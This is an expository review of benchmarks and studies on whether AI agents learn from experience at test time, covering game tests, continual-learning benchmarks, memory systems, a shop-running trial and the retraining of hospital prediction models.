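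Li and colleagues emphasise that the best people reached a higher peak than any agent, but they chose the human groups by peak score, separately for each game. The human peak of 84.3 therefore combines the highest result among 21 to 30 people in each of 20 games, and no single student achieved it. The models' peaks are averages over three runs, without this selection. Even compared with the selected students, Opus 5.5 and Astra had higher means and learned more over the attempts. The average student did worse than ten of the 11 models on all three measures.

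The benchmark also includes a stateless baseline, in which each attempt starts without any memory of the earlier ones. In a simpler harness, Opus 5 averaged 36.6 in this baseline and 48.2 when its prompt contained the complete record of earlier attempts. Kimi K3 averaged 31.9 and 48.0. Having the record therefore raised the average by about 12 points for Opus 5 and 16 for Kimi K3. Without it, Opus 5's scores fell slightly over the attempts.

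Other versions of this harness stored lessons instead of the full record. For Kimi K3, the full record worked best on every measure. Opus 5 had a slightly higher mean (51.3) with EvoTest, a method that rewrites its own instructions after each attempt, than with the full record. But stored lessons can go wrong in the way that Hou and colleagues describe for summaries. In a game about combining gems, EvoTest tried one combination of better gems, which failed, and then wrote an instruction never to try any others. One of those would have succeeded, but EvoTest was no longer working from the record that showed how little it had tested.

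The choice of harness also mattered here. Opus 5 averaged 53.8 in OpenCode and 62.3 in Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding harness. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 41.1 in OpenCode and 54.8 in OpenAI's Codex, and its learning gain was 22.2 in Codex, up from 14.5 in OpenCode. Models may work best in the harness their developers trained them to use, so a ranking of models in one shared harness partly measures how well the harness suits each of them.

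### Where the agents stopped learning

Some agents settled for a strategy that only partly worked. In one run of the gem game, Opus 5 concluded after a failure that its most valuable gems could never be combined. It then repeated a plan worth 426 points when 791 were possible. The model had stopped testing a belief it considered settled. Unlike in the EvoTest case, the lesson had not been forced into the prompt by the software running the agent, OpenCode.

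Li and colleagues compared the best three students in each fixed game with Opus 5 agents using six methods of keeping experience. The students varied their play more from one attempt to the next. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, their consecutive attempts averaged 0.54, compared with 0.66 for the agents. After a drop in score, the students set a new personal best on the next attempt 33% of the time, and the agents 22%. The human figure comes from only 39 drops, and the students were again chosen for doing well.

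Agents did better when a game needed long calculations or many steps in the right order. In a game where players predict a hidden machine's output, Opus 5 wrote one program to search for the machine's rules and another to check that only one set of rules fitted its data. It then scored 100. The two best students in this game tested the machine 40 and 17 times in their first attempts but hardly at all by their last.

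A model can learn a rule correctly and still fail to plan with it. In a game about an inn, guests have to avoid rooms and neighbours that are taboo for them. Opus 5 had correctly noted that actors couldn't stay beside scholars and that guests with lanterns couldn't have rooms with mirrors. But it gave each guest the first suitable room, which left no safe room for the last one, an actor. On its next attempt it kept some rooms free, and its score rose from 100 to 115, against a reference score of 200. The guests were different, though, so the improvement may not be due to the new plan.

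In half of the games, the rules stay the same between attempts but the menus, guests or characters change, so remembering which move worked does not help by itself. To measure the effect of these changes, the team also ran versions in which nothing changed and compared how many points an agent gained per attempt.

| Agent | Same situation each time | New situation each time |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.10 | 3.51 |
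| Qwen 3.8 Max | 3.16 | 3.57 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.90 | 2.23 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenCode | 3.72 | 1.78 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 2.51 | 2.71 |

Sonnet 5 improved fastest when the situation repeated, but less than half as fast when the situation changed. Some of the apparent learning in the first condition was probably memory of particular moves. In a game about choosing dishes for a king, for example, GPT-5 Mini noted that it should always serve the dish at the same position on the menu, and kept doing so after the menu had changed and the king had rejected the dish. Opus 5 instead worked out which features the king wanted and found dishes with them on each new menu.

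### How new were the games?

The format of ARC-AGI-3 has been public since a preview in July 2025, so developers can prepare for it, as they could for the earlier ARC puzzles. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper reports that Google's Gemini 3 named the right colour for each number in a puzzle, although the prompt never said which number meant which colour. This suggests that the earlier puzzles had been used in training. Models can't memorise the answers to the private games, but they may have practised at length on similar ones, and outsiders can't tell how much of this practice Astra had.

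Learn2Play Bench partly addresses this worry because it appeared in October 2026, after the models it tested were released. Astra's lower score there doesn't show that it learns badly in unfamiliar formats, since 100 on that benchmark means near-perfect play, while 100% on ARC-AGI-3 means matching a median successful player. Learn2Play Bench also uses a familiar format, a text game with a list of actions. ARC-AGI-3 has become less useful for comparing new models. thezvi's *AI #197* names GPT-6.2 Astra as the latest frontier model, and an earlier version already scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, so only the standard harness leaves room for improvement.

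The rules of both benchmarks are also unusually easy to learn, because they never change during a game and the same move in the same state always has the same result. One clear counterexample is therefore enough to rule out a theory. When chance affects the result, a single observation is weaker evidence. Suppose warehouse staff rejected 60% of parcels with folded labels and 40% of the others. Seeing one parcel with a folded label rejected would be only 1.5 times as likely if folds mattered as if they didn't, and seeing one accepted would count against the correct rule. OPINE-World's method covers only games without chance and, according to the paper, would need significant extensions for anything else.

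The tests also let players recover from mistakes. In ARC-AGI-3 a player can restart a level, and in Learn2Play Bench a player who ruins one attempt has several more. A crocodile that eats an untreated toad can't try again. ARC Prize says that its games don't represent the open-endedness of the real world, and it doesn't claim that Astra has human-level general intelligence.

Some real tasks resemble these games. If the shipping company's assistant has to learn the private scripting language, it can run a script, read the error and try again, and the language will behave the same way each time. Judging by Astra and Opus 5.5, a current model in a good harness could probably learn much of such a language this way. The staff's unwritten rule about folded labels is simpler to state than most of the games' rules, but the assistant would have to learn it from parcels returned days later, with nobody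 to tell it which feature of the parcel had caused the problem.

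## Do AI agents get better at a job by doing it?

Office work rarely gives an agent the quick feedback and fixed rules of a game. Someone who answers questions about a company's sales gets a different question each time, but the questions depend on the same background knowledge, such as which table holds the refunds. People learn this over a few weeks. To test whether an agent does too, researchers give it a series of related tasks and let it keep the full record of its work, its own notes or updated weights from one task to the next.

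### Separating learning from skill

A rising score doesn't prove that an agent is learning, because the later tasks may be easier. A high score doesn't prove it either, because the model may have been good at the job from the start. A stateless baseline deals with both problems, because the system's skill and the difficulty of the task affect its scores with and without memory equally. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, divide the difference between the two scores by the room left for improvement:

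gain = (*S*_history − *S*_stateless) / (*S*_max − *S*_stateless).

For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 8.2 points on 40 questions about a database when it started each one afresh, and 22.1 when it could look back at the earlier ones. The maximum was 40, so its gain was 13.9 of a possible 31.8 points, or 44%. This is calculated in the same way as the share of mismatch that adaptation recovers, but with the highest possible score in place of the score of a system prepared for the new conditions.

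That substitution makes the gain look small. To get all 40 points, the agent would have to answer even the first question without looking at the database, which no learner could do. An agent with a gain of 44% may therefore have learned at least half of what there was to learn.

A system can also have a high gain because it started out badly. In one of the benchmark's six domains, Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad had the largest gain of the 12 systems but the worst final score. It did so poorly without its notes that it had the most room to improve. Gain measures learning, but someone choosing an agent for a job also needs to know its final score.

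### Six jobs with something to learn

Continual Learning Bench (a different test from the CL-bench of Dou and colleagues) contains about 300 tasks in six domains. Agents fix bugs in two Python libraries, answer questions about a database, map the radio channels in use across a band, estimate survival with a fictional disease, forecast furniture sales and play poker against opponents with fixed habits. The tasks in each domain share something that the agent can learn only by working on them. For example, one poker opponent calls every bet and never folds, so bluffing against it is pointless. Two or three experts in each domain checked that the work was realistic and that experience should help.

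In the database domain, the agent may run up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and a correct answer scores higher the fewer queries it uses. The column names are cryptic, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for other products. An agent that remembers these details can answer a later question with one query instead of several.

After question 20 the database changes. Electronics gets a new column of updated prices, but the old price column stays. Dates of instrument reviews move into separate year and month columns, and 30% of the old values disappear. Another table gets the suffix "_legacy" and loses some rows. Some old queries still run and return believable but wrong numbers, so the agent has the same problem as the assistant that learned a library function before the order of its inputs changed.

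Asawa and colleagues ran most systems five times. The simplest system put the full history of earlier tasks in the context. Others kept a notepad that the model rewrote, or used one of two memory systems, Mem0 or ACE. Mem0 extracts facts from each step and retrieves the ten most relevant. ACE keeps a list of lessons and updates it after every task.

| System | Model | Gain | Cost of all six domains |
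|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% ± 3.6 | $30 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% ± 5.7 | $39 |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% ± 5.9 | $18 |
| Full history | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% ± 9.1 | $18 |
| Full history | Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.5% ± 4.1 | $50 |
| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% ± 3.4 | $32 |
| Full history | Gemini 3 Flash | 16.4% ± 3.8 | $8 |
| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% ± 2.5 | $63 |
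| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% ± 3.0 | $14 |
| Full history | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2% ± 3.8 | $15 |

Full history had the highest gain, and no memory system clearly beat it with the same model. With GPT-5.4, Mem0 matched its gain but had a lower final score, and ACE cost more than three times as much for less than half the gain. Larger models didn't learn more. Opus 4.7 gained less than Sonnet 4.6, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gained less than the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash. These models date from early 2026 or before, and none of the systems updated its weights.

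The effect of experience differed greatly between domains. For the leading system, experience helped most with sales forecasts and radio channels, and made little difference to bug fixing, poker and the disease studies. Experience could also make results worse. Sonnet 4.6 won 317 big blinds (the larger of the two forced bets in poker) when it played each of 120 hands afresh, but only 115 when it kept notes on its opponents. With the same notepad, it made the best sales forecasts of any system.

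### Old beliefs and overreactions

A common failure in Continual Learning Bench was that agents formed a wrong belief early and kept it, even though the feedback showed that their answers were wrong. Opus 4.7 also held on to wrong theories when it played ARC-AGI-3, but in that case winning a level had made the theories seem right.

Agents also made the opposite mistake of giving the latest result too much weight. In the sales domain, one agent decided it had overestimated demand in New York the year before, and forecast flat sales of about 230 king-size bed frames a year. Its score barely changed, from 0.945 to 0.936. It then decided it had underestimated demand, and forecast 321 frames for the next year, rising to 580 four years later. It should have given more weight to the several years of sales in its record than to one year's error.

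In the disease domain, an agent failed to use information it had already seen. Each study measured only some of the patients' characteristics, so the agent had to use earlier studies to estimate survival for the groups the current data didn't cover. At the fifteenth study, there were 28 such groups. The agent concluded that they belonged to "a different study schema" and gave them all the same estimate, although it had seen the relevant variables in three earlier sets of studies.

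Asawa and colleagues measured how well systems carried knowledge across a change by splitting each gain into the part from the first task after conditions changed and the part from later tasks. Almost none of GPT-5.4's gain with full history came from the first task after a change, so it mostly learned each new situation as it went along. Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad carried over the most but adapted less well afterwards. The published totals for the database domain cover all 40 questions, so they don't show how much the migration itself lowered performance.

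### A ladder of assignments

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) comes closer to professional work. More than 50 experts wrote its 120 tasks, which come from 89 occupations, and each task has five assignments that build on one another. In one task, a chip team uses an old version of a processor design. The agent first lists the later bug fixes that affect the team's chip. It then uses this list to diagnose a faulty counter, adapts the fixes to the old design, checks the design's security, and writes a notice for customers who bought an even older chip.

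Each of the 120 tasks has five levels, and to reach the next level an agent must get every item right on a checklist that averages 27 items. The best of 17 systems, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, passed 42.2% of the levels with one submission per level. When it could see which category of the checklist it had failed and submit once more, it passed 47.7% of the levels and completed all five in 28 tasks (23.3%). The median system passed the first level in 62.5% of tasks and all five in 8.3%.

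These figures can't show how much any system learned, though they look like evidence of weak learning. An agent that learned nothing and had a 75% chance of passing each level it reached would clear 46% of all levels and finish 24% of the tasks, almost exactly what Opus 5 did. Opus 5 may still have learned a good deal, because the checklists get longer from level to level and it kept passing most of the levels it reached.

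The benchmark has no stateless baseline. *Continual Learning Exam* proposes one that resets the harness to its initial state before each task. Comparing agents with this baseline would show what they carry over from one occupation's task to the next, but not what they learn within a task, because a task's later levels need files from its earlier ones.

The harness mattered here, as it did in Learn2Play Bench. All six models that ran in both Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw, two harnesses that keep memories and skills between tasks, cleared more levels in Hermes-Agent. With feedback, they averaged 28.2% in Hermes-Agent and 16.8% in OpenClaw. Feedback and a second attempt raised scores for 16 of the 17 systems, by a median of 5.3 points. Sonnet 5 gained 13.2 points. A second attempt would probably have helped even without feedback, so not all of the gain is learning.

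### Should an agent keep its experience in context or in weights?

Unlike these tests, *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time* (November 2026) compares the routes directly. It uses one model, Qwen3.5-9B, which has nine billion weights. Its 109 tasks come from four environments: bugs in one Python library, file management through a set of apps, measurements in a simulated laboratory, and faulty queries to one financial database.

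On each new task, the agent made 16 attempts in parallel, and only these counted towards its score. It could then learn from the attempts and practise on the task before moving on. Any learning that raised its score on a task therefore had to come from earlier tasks. The researchers ran each series of tasks in five different orders.

The agent adapted through context by keeping records of earlier attempts and their results. It also adapted through its weights, by training a LoRA adapter with reinforcement learning and carrying the adapter from task to task. The training compares each attempt's reward with the average of its group. If four of 16 attempts succeed and earn 1 while the rest earn 0, the average is 0.25, so successful attempts get a signal of +0.75 and failed ones get −0.25. Training then makes the choices in the successful attempts more likely.

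| Environment | No adaptation | Weights only | Context only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Library bugs | 13.4% | 21.8% | 33.4% | 37.6% |
| File management | 57.7% | 61.3% | 78.2% | 74.5% |
| Laboratory | 15.6% | 31.8% | 53.2% | 58.1% |
| Database queries | 28.5% | 33.1% | 32.7% | 36.3% |
| Average | 28.8% | 37.0% | 49.4% | 51.6% |

Most of the agent's improvement came from context, which added 20.6 points, compared with 8.2 for training. Adding training to context raised the score by only another 2.2 points and lowered the score for file management. The two columns with context show the version with the highest average, which kept only successful attempts. When the agent also kept failed attempts, context alone reached 43.5% and training added 6.3 points, with gains in all 20 series. Training may matter more when the records in the context are less carefully chosen.

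The type of training mattered too. With self-distillation, where the teacher's input included a successful attempt or the feedback, the average fell to 27.1%, slightly below that of the agent that didn't adapt.

### Why experience made the agent skip its checks

An agent looks things up either to learn a lasting fact about its environment, such as where a file is or how an app's commands work, or to check whether the answer it has just produced is right. Records of earlier work can supply the lasting facts, but they can't show whether a new answer is correct.

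With its records, Qwen rightly stopped looking up facts it already had. On the last laboratory task of one series, it surveyed its surroundings about twice per attempt and succeeded every time, while the version with trained weights and no records surveyed them about five times and succeeded in five of 16 attempts. But Qwen with records also checked its answers less. When working with the database, it increasingly submitted a corrected query without running any query first. It finished more attempts and submitted more correct answers, but also more wrong ones.

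One example is a task in which the agent had to split a $119 electricity bill equally with three roommates. In one attempt, the agent with records asked each roommate for $31.25 instead of $29.75. After it was also trained, the agent calculated 119 / 4, sent the requests and read them back before submitting. It succeeded in all 16 attempts with both records and training, compared with ten of 16 with records alone.

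Reinforcement learning probably restores checks because the agent is more likely to earn the reward when it catches its own mistakes. It didn't undo the useful savings, so the agent still looked up fewer facts about its environment. But the researchers didn't test this explanation by forcing or forbidding checks, and they say their observations don't establish what caused the gains.

Checking also helps only when the agent can recognise a wrong answer. In another database task, the agent with both kinds of adaptation ran a query in every attempt but succeeded in two of 16. In one attempt the query returned 9, a plausible but wrong answer, and the agent submitted it. The agent that combined records with self-distillation never ran a query on that task and succeeded six times.

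These results come from one small model. Nobody has shown that a frontier model would drop its checks as readily, or that training would add as much to what it learns from context.

### When agents rewrite their own lessons

To save space in the context window, most memory systems have a model condense its experience into short lessons and keep revising them. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, found that the revising itself damages the lessons.

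In one experiment, GPT-5.4 got worse at ARC-style grid puzzles as it repeatedly wrote lessons from the correct solutions. On 33 puzzles that it could already solve at least some of the time, its average success rate per attempt was 58.5% without lessons, 55.1% after one pass through the puzzles and 38.5% after ten. The fall from the first pass to the tenth is the best evidence of the decline, because the model had lessons both times. The score without lessons may be slightly too high, because only puzzles the model had already solved were chosen.

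Every solution the model learned from was correct, so bad examples can't explain the decline. On a smaller set of 19 puzzles, the model kept a perfect score when it wrote its lessons from all the solutions at once, even after 50 rounds of revision. Its score fell to about half when it revised the lessons after every puzzle.

Suppose the shipping company's assistant notes that one warehouse rejects parcels with folded labels if they arrive before noon. A later revision might shorten this to "warehouses reject folded labels", and another might merge it with a note about torn labels. The notes would then no longer show where or when the rule applies. Zhang and colleagues found that models grouped experiences that didn't belong together, dropped the conditions under which a lesson held, and drew general rules from examples that were too similar.

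Newer models have the same problem to a lesser degree. Zhang and colleagues let four of them manage their own memory through 400 steps of the puzzle series.

| Model | No memory | Best score with memory | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

At the end, Sonnet 5 still benefited from its memory, GLM had lost the whole benefit, and GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek would have done better without a memory. The best scores are slightly too high, because the highest point of a noisy curve is partly due to luck.

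In most of Zhang and colleagues' comparisons, keeping the original records was at least as good as condensing them. On a simulated shopping site, the success rate with condensed lessons fell from 64% after eight examples to 20% after 128, the same as with no memory, while agents using the original records kept doing well. When agents could choose, they mostly kept the records and got about twice as many puzzles right as agents that had to condense everything. The team doesn't consider this a permanent solution, because records grow without limit and an agent can't easily combine what is in them.

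Rewriting does seem to work over a few attempts at one task. *EvoTest*, the method that went wrong with the gems in Learn2Play Bench, won two games in its developers' own tests, and the other methods won none.

### Keeping only lessons that pass a test

An alternative to rewriting is to store each lesson as a separate claim with the evidence for it. *Holding a Steady Course* (Fan, Steenhoek and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called KEEL that does this. After each task, a program checks the result item by item, and a model links each check to what the agent did. A procedure that passed becomes a provisional claim, which later success can confirm. If a later check contradicts the claim, KEEL hides it from the agent, and any corrected version is tested as a new claim.

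On 166 tasks in 20 groups, KEEL raised Claude Opus 4.6's success rate from 44.0% to 65.7%, compared with 53.6% for the benchmark's own method of collecting skills. The gain was 6.0 points for GPT-5.6 Sol and 4.2 for GPT-5.4. The two methods did equally well on the first task in each group, when neither had any experience to use, and KEEL led from the second task on. This suggests that the gain came from experience and not from a better prompt.

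Opus scored higher with only the lessons from failures (63.9%) than with only the procedures from successes (59.0%). The full system cost 80 cents a task, compared with 19 cents without any memory.

Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, got worse, falling from 37.3% to 28.9%. Fan and colleagues suggest that it may have misread the evidence when writing its claims or had trouble using those claims. KEEL also depends on a program that can check parts of the work, and most offices don't have one.

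### One agent's experience, many agents' memory

Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, tested whether lessons one agent stored can help an agent running on a different model. They work for The Memory Company, which makes the memory system they used.

In one experiment, agents handled banking requests from simulated customers and could search about 700 policy documents. After each conversation, the agent wrote a lesson in the form "when this happens, do that". Sometimes it knew only whether it had succeeded, and sometimes it also saw the correct steps after a failure. Each of the 97 tasks came up four times. When Mistral Large, an open-weight model, knew only whether it had succeeded, it was right 1.6 times as often as without memory. With corrections, it was right 2.6 times as often. Corrections raised Claude Sonnet 5's success rate from 24.8% to 39.7%.

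The models then swapped memories. Mistral's success rate rose by 22.4 points over its own baseline when it read Sonnet's lessons, and Sonnet's rose by 6.6 points when it read Mistral's. The test used the same 97 tasks that had produced the lessons, and the corrections had contained the solutions to those tasks. The results are therefore better evidence that memories can pass on answers than that they improve general skill. Passing on answers still has some value, because real customers repeat each other's requests.

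Other work suggests that the effect of sharing memory depends on which harness adds to the other's. *EpiCon* (2026) had two harnesses, running the same model, take turns adding to one memory. On ParseBench, one of its benchmarks, the weaker harness improved from 52.3 to 65.9 after the stronger one added to its memory. When the roles were reversed, the stronger harness fell from 63.4 to 58.9. Across all 11 benchmarks, reading a memory built by another harness raised scores by 4.2 points on average.

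*Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026) found that sharing experience between users helped most when an agent had no relevant experience of its own, and that larger pools of shared experience didn't reliably improve results. It recommends sharing general guidance but applying it according to each user's requirements. For example, a lesson about how an airline's booking form works is useful to everybody, but one customer's dislike of early flights is relevant only to that customer.

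### An agent that ran a shop

Another trial, Project Vend, put an agent in charge of a real business. Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, let Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Claude chose the stock, set prices and talked to customers over the office messaging system. The shop's full history would not have fitted in its context window, so it kept notes on things such as its cash balance.

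According to Anthropic's June 2025 account of the first phase, the shop lost money and the agent didn't reliably learn from its mistakes. An employee pointed out that a discount for Anthropic staff made little sense when nearly all the customers worked there. The agent agreed and announced that it would end the discounts, but within days it offered them again.

In December 2025, Anthropic described a second phase in which the shop did much better and most of the loss-making weeks disappeared. By then the company had switched to newer Claude models, given the agent better records of its customers and costs, and made it check prices and delivery times before promising anything. People had made all of these changes. The trial did not compare the agent with a version that kept no memory of earlier work, so nobody can say how much the agent itself learned from running the shop.

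## Which kinds and speeds of change can adaptation follow?

In *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026), a team from the University of California, Berkeley, and elsewhere tested ways of updating a language model under four kinds of change: new subjects, changed facts, slow drift, and conditions that the model's own actions alter. A shop can face all four: it may start selling a new kind of product, a supplier may raise a price, customers' tastes may drift over several years, and every order the shop places changes what is on its shelves.

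### Eight ways to update one small model

The team started from Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion weights, with its step-by-step reasoning switched off. They compared eight methods.

| Method | What carries over to the next stage | How it learns |
|---|---|---|
| GEPA | A written prompt | Rewrites the prompt and keeps the versions that score best |
| ACE | A list of written lessons | Adds, keeps or drops lessons |
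| SFT | The weights | Ordinary fine-tuning on the right answers |
| SDFT | The weights | Fine-tuning that also pulls the model towards its previous version's answers |
| GRPO | The weights | Reinforcement learning that compares eight sampled answers |
| SDPO | The weights | Training on the better and worse of the model's own answers |
| Cartridges | The main model, unchanged | Trains a new block of compressed memory at each stage |
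| In-place TTT | The model, without its temporary changes | Adjusts some weights while reading each input, then resets them |

For the first three kinds of change, the model went through a series of stages, with about 500 training examples in each. After each stage, the team tested it on every stage in the series, including those still to come. Write *R*(*i*, *j*) for the accuracy on stage *j* after training on the first *i* stages, so that *R*(0, *j*) is the score before any training. With *K* stages,

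backward transfer = Σ [*R*(*K*, *k*) − *R*(*k*, *k*)] / (*K* − 1), summed over *k* = 1 to *K* − 1,

forward transfer = Σ [*R*(*k* − 1, *k*) − *R*(0, *k*)] / (*K* − 1), summed over *k* = 2 to *K*.

Backward transfer is negative when later training damages earlier skills. Forward transfer is positive when earlier training helps with a stage the model hasn't trained on yet. Suppose a model scores 40% on questions about company accounts at the start, 45% after training on another subject, 75% after training on accounts, and 42% at the end. The rise from 40% to 45% adds 5 points to the forward sum, and the drop from 75% to 42% subtracts 33 points from the backward sum.

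### New subjects

The first series went from using software tools to questions about company accounts and then to biology. GEPA raised the accounts score by almost 40%, then lost nearly all of that gain during the biology stage. ACE followed a similar pattern. A prompt is quick to change because one rewrite can alter the model's behaviour on every question. But GEPA scores each rewrite only on the current stage, so once the questions are about biology, a rewrite can drop advice about balance sheets without lowering its score. Some of the loss may also come from formatting, since each subject required its own answer format and an answer in the wrong format scored zero.

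SDFT was the only method that finished at or above its starting level in all three subjects. Its training goal combines the new answers with those of the previous version of the model. If the two count equally and the previous version gives one answer 90% probability, training aims to leave that answer with at least 45%. This helps the model keep answers that are still right, but it also preserves outdated ones, such as the name of a town's former mayor after a new one has been elected.

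### Changed facts

The team compared copies of Wikipedia from November 2025 to February 2026 to find facts that had changed from one copy to the next. They trained the model on the changed facts and tested it on both those and facts that had stayed the same. GEPA did best on the changed facts, scoring 0.18 at the first stage and 0.24 at the third, where 1 is perfect. Its score on stable facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26, a drop of about three of the 50 questions. SDFT's score on stable facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15, and the team concluded that it had corrupted facts that should not have changed.

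A second version of the test, in the paper's appendix, undermines that conclusion. It leaves out the many recorded changes that were only edits to formatting or lists, and it gives partial credit for partly right answers. On this version, SDFT's and SDPO's scores on stable facts hardly moved, so most of the apparent damage probably came from the original test. SDFT still failed to learn the changed facts. SDPO and GRPO reached about 0.22 at the last stage, compared with 0.17 for SDPO's model before training.

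GRPO's gain may be small because it can reward a new name only if the model produces that name in one of its eight attempts. Search corrected most of GPT-5.6 Luna's outdated answers, but Luna is a stronger model and answered different questions.

### Slow drift

In the test of slow drift, the model read American companies' annual reports from 2015 to 2020, one year at a time, and predicted whether each company's share price would rise or fall over the next 30 days. Before training, it was right about half the time. A single report contains little information about the share price, so a method has to combine weak evidence from many reports.

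GRPO got worse on both past and future years. When a share price rises by luck, GRPO rewards every answer that predicted a rise, whatever the reasoning behind it. GEPA's prompt filled up with generic financial advice, and its accuracy on future years also fell. SDFT changed more slowly, and its accuracy on future years rose to about 62%.

This is weak evidence that SDFT learned a lasting pattern. By the end of the series, only one future year was left, with 50 test reports, so the score has a standard error of about seven points. SDFT's accuracy on past years also stayed at about 50%, which would be odd if it had learned something that holds from year to year.

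### Change that the agent causes

In the fourth test, agents carried out chains of tasks in web apps. An agent might create an email label, rename it, and then apply it to a message. Getting the first step wrong makes the later ones impossible. This test covered only two of the eight methods, ACE on a 32-billion-weight version of Qwen and SFT on the small version.

ACE raised the larger model's success rate on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5%, though the team kept no separate set of chains for testing. The small model completed no chain longer than one step before training, but after SFT it completed 40% of three-step chains, 20% of five-step chains and 6.7% of ten-step chains. A model that passed each step 74% of the time, whatever the chain's length, would do about as well, so the decline doesn't show that individual steps were harder in longer chains.

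SFT's result is weak evidence about learning from experience, because the small model trained on successful runs by larger models. The first three tests also supplied the right answers and marked where each stage began. A released system would often have to notice the change and find the new answer itself. The team points out that the ranking of the methods might also differ for a larger model, or for one that reasons before answering.

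No method did best on every kind of change, because different kinds call for opposite responses. When a city gets a new mayor, a system should update its answer at once, but one surprising year of share prices should hardly alter its forecast. Each method largely fixes in advance how strongly new evidence overrides old, so a setting that suits one kind of change will be wrong for another. A better system would first have to identify the kind of change, which none of the eight methods does.

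### How far apart must changes be?

Even a method that suits the kind of change needs time to work. In a hypothetical example, an adapting system scores 30% on the first ten tasks after each change, while it learns the new conditions, and then 70% until the next change. A fixed general system always scores 45%.

If changes come every *n* tasks, and *n* is at least 10, the adapting system's average score is

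[10 × 30 + (*n* − 10) × 70] / *n* = 70 − 400/*n*.

This is above 45 only if 400/*n* is less than 25, so *n* must be greater than 16. The adapting system averages 50% with 20 tasks between changes and 66% with 100. With ten, it never gets above 30%.

More generally, let *d* be the number of tasks the system needs to recover, *S* its score during that time, *A* its score afterwards, and *G* the score of the fixed system. As long as *A* is above *G* and *S* is no higher than *G*, adaptation wins if

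*n* > *d* × (*A* − *S*) / (*A* − *G*).

| What changes in the example | Calculation | Tasks needed between changes |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 × 40 / 25 | more than 16 |
| The system detects the change sooner and recovers in 6 tasks | 6 × 40 / 25 | more than 9.6 |
| It starts at 40% after each change | 10 × 30 / 25 | more than 12 |
| Four copies share what they learn | 2.5 × 40 / 25 | more than 4 for each copy |
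| It recovers only to 60% | 10 × 30 / 15 | more than 20 |
| The fixed system scores 60% | 10 × 40 / 10 | more than 40 |

The row for four copies assumes that they all face the same change and share lessons perfectly, so each needs only a quarter of the experience. An adapting system could also switch to the general method as soon as it detected a change. It would then score 45% while relearning, and adaptation would be worthwhile whenever there were more than ten tasks between changes. But a detector that reacts to every bad result can raise false alarms, and a false alarm that makes the system discard what it knows does as much harm as a real change.

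Late feedback increases *d*. Suppose the shipping company's assistant handles 1,000 parcels a day, learns about rejections after a week, and faces new warehouse rules every week. It then handles 7,000 parcels between changes, far more than 16, but *d* is also at least 7,000, so adaptation never produces a net benefit.

Unannounced changes also lowered most agents' scores in a test with hidden rules. *AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) had eight language models choose among four actions in simulated cases from fields such as finance and healthcare. A hidden rule determined which action was best. Partway through, without warning, one factor in the rule was replaced and the effect of another was reversed. Agents could run test queries at any time and received scores for their decisions. On the benchmark's scale, random choices score 0 and perfect ones 100.

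In a version of the test where the rule never changed, the models scored 6.2 points higher on average, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 14.7 points higher. GPT-6 Sol did about equally well in both versions, and the weakest models gained less than a point, since they struggled to learn even a rule that stayed the same. Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest overall score, 67.3, and was best at identifying what had changed. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash averaged more distinct queries than Gemini, 113 to 88, but scored only 52.9. The test was harder than many jobs would be, because the software removed earlier cases from the context, leaving only the scores and the agent's own test queries.

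### What hospital records show

Hospital records make it possible to measure drift over years. In *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model*, Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026) replayed five years of records from Perth Children's Hospital in Australia to compare a model that never changed with versions retrained at different intervals. The model estimates the chance that each child arriving in the emergency department will be admitted, and the sum of these chances predicts how many beds the hospital will need that day.

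| Retraining | Average daily error, in beds | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly | 2.57 | 0.843 |
| Monthly | 2.73 | 0.844 |
| Every three months | 3.69 | 0.842 |
| Yearly | 4.08 | 0.837 |
| Every three years | 5.86 | 0.843 |
| Never | 7.69 | 0.822 |

The ranking score is the probability that the model gives a child who was admitted a higher chance of admission than one who went home. The old model's score hardly changed, so it could still rank children by how likely they were to need a bed, but it increasingly underestimated how many would be admitted. By 2024 its error had reached 10.6 beds a day, in a hospital that admitted about 38 children a day, while the error of the version retrained weekly was 1.8. Monthly retraining was not significantly worse than weekly and needed a quarter of the computing.

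More frequent updating can also fail to improve a model. *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* (Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel, 2021) studied a model that predicts whether a patient will die within a year of a lung transplant. Without updates, its Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, was 0.118 (lower is better). Refitting all 15 of the model's numbers every quarter, using only that quarter's patients, also gave 0.118. Adjusting a single number, which shifts every prediction up or down together, gave 0.113.

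Each quarter had about 60 deaths, or four for each of the 15 numbers, so a full refit picked up a lot of noise. Refitting the model every quarter on the latest two years of patients also gave 0.113. Even this simulation favored frequent updating, because it updated the model with one quarter's results before testing it on the next quarter's patients, whereas a hospital would have to wait a year to learn who had survived.

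Updating makes little difference when conditions are stable. *Machine learning and clinician predictions of antibiotic resistance in Enterobacterales bloodstream infections* compares original, retrained and incrementally updated models that predict resistance to seven antibiotics. Resistance rates were fairly steady, and all three kinds of model performed about equally well on the next year's data.

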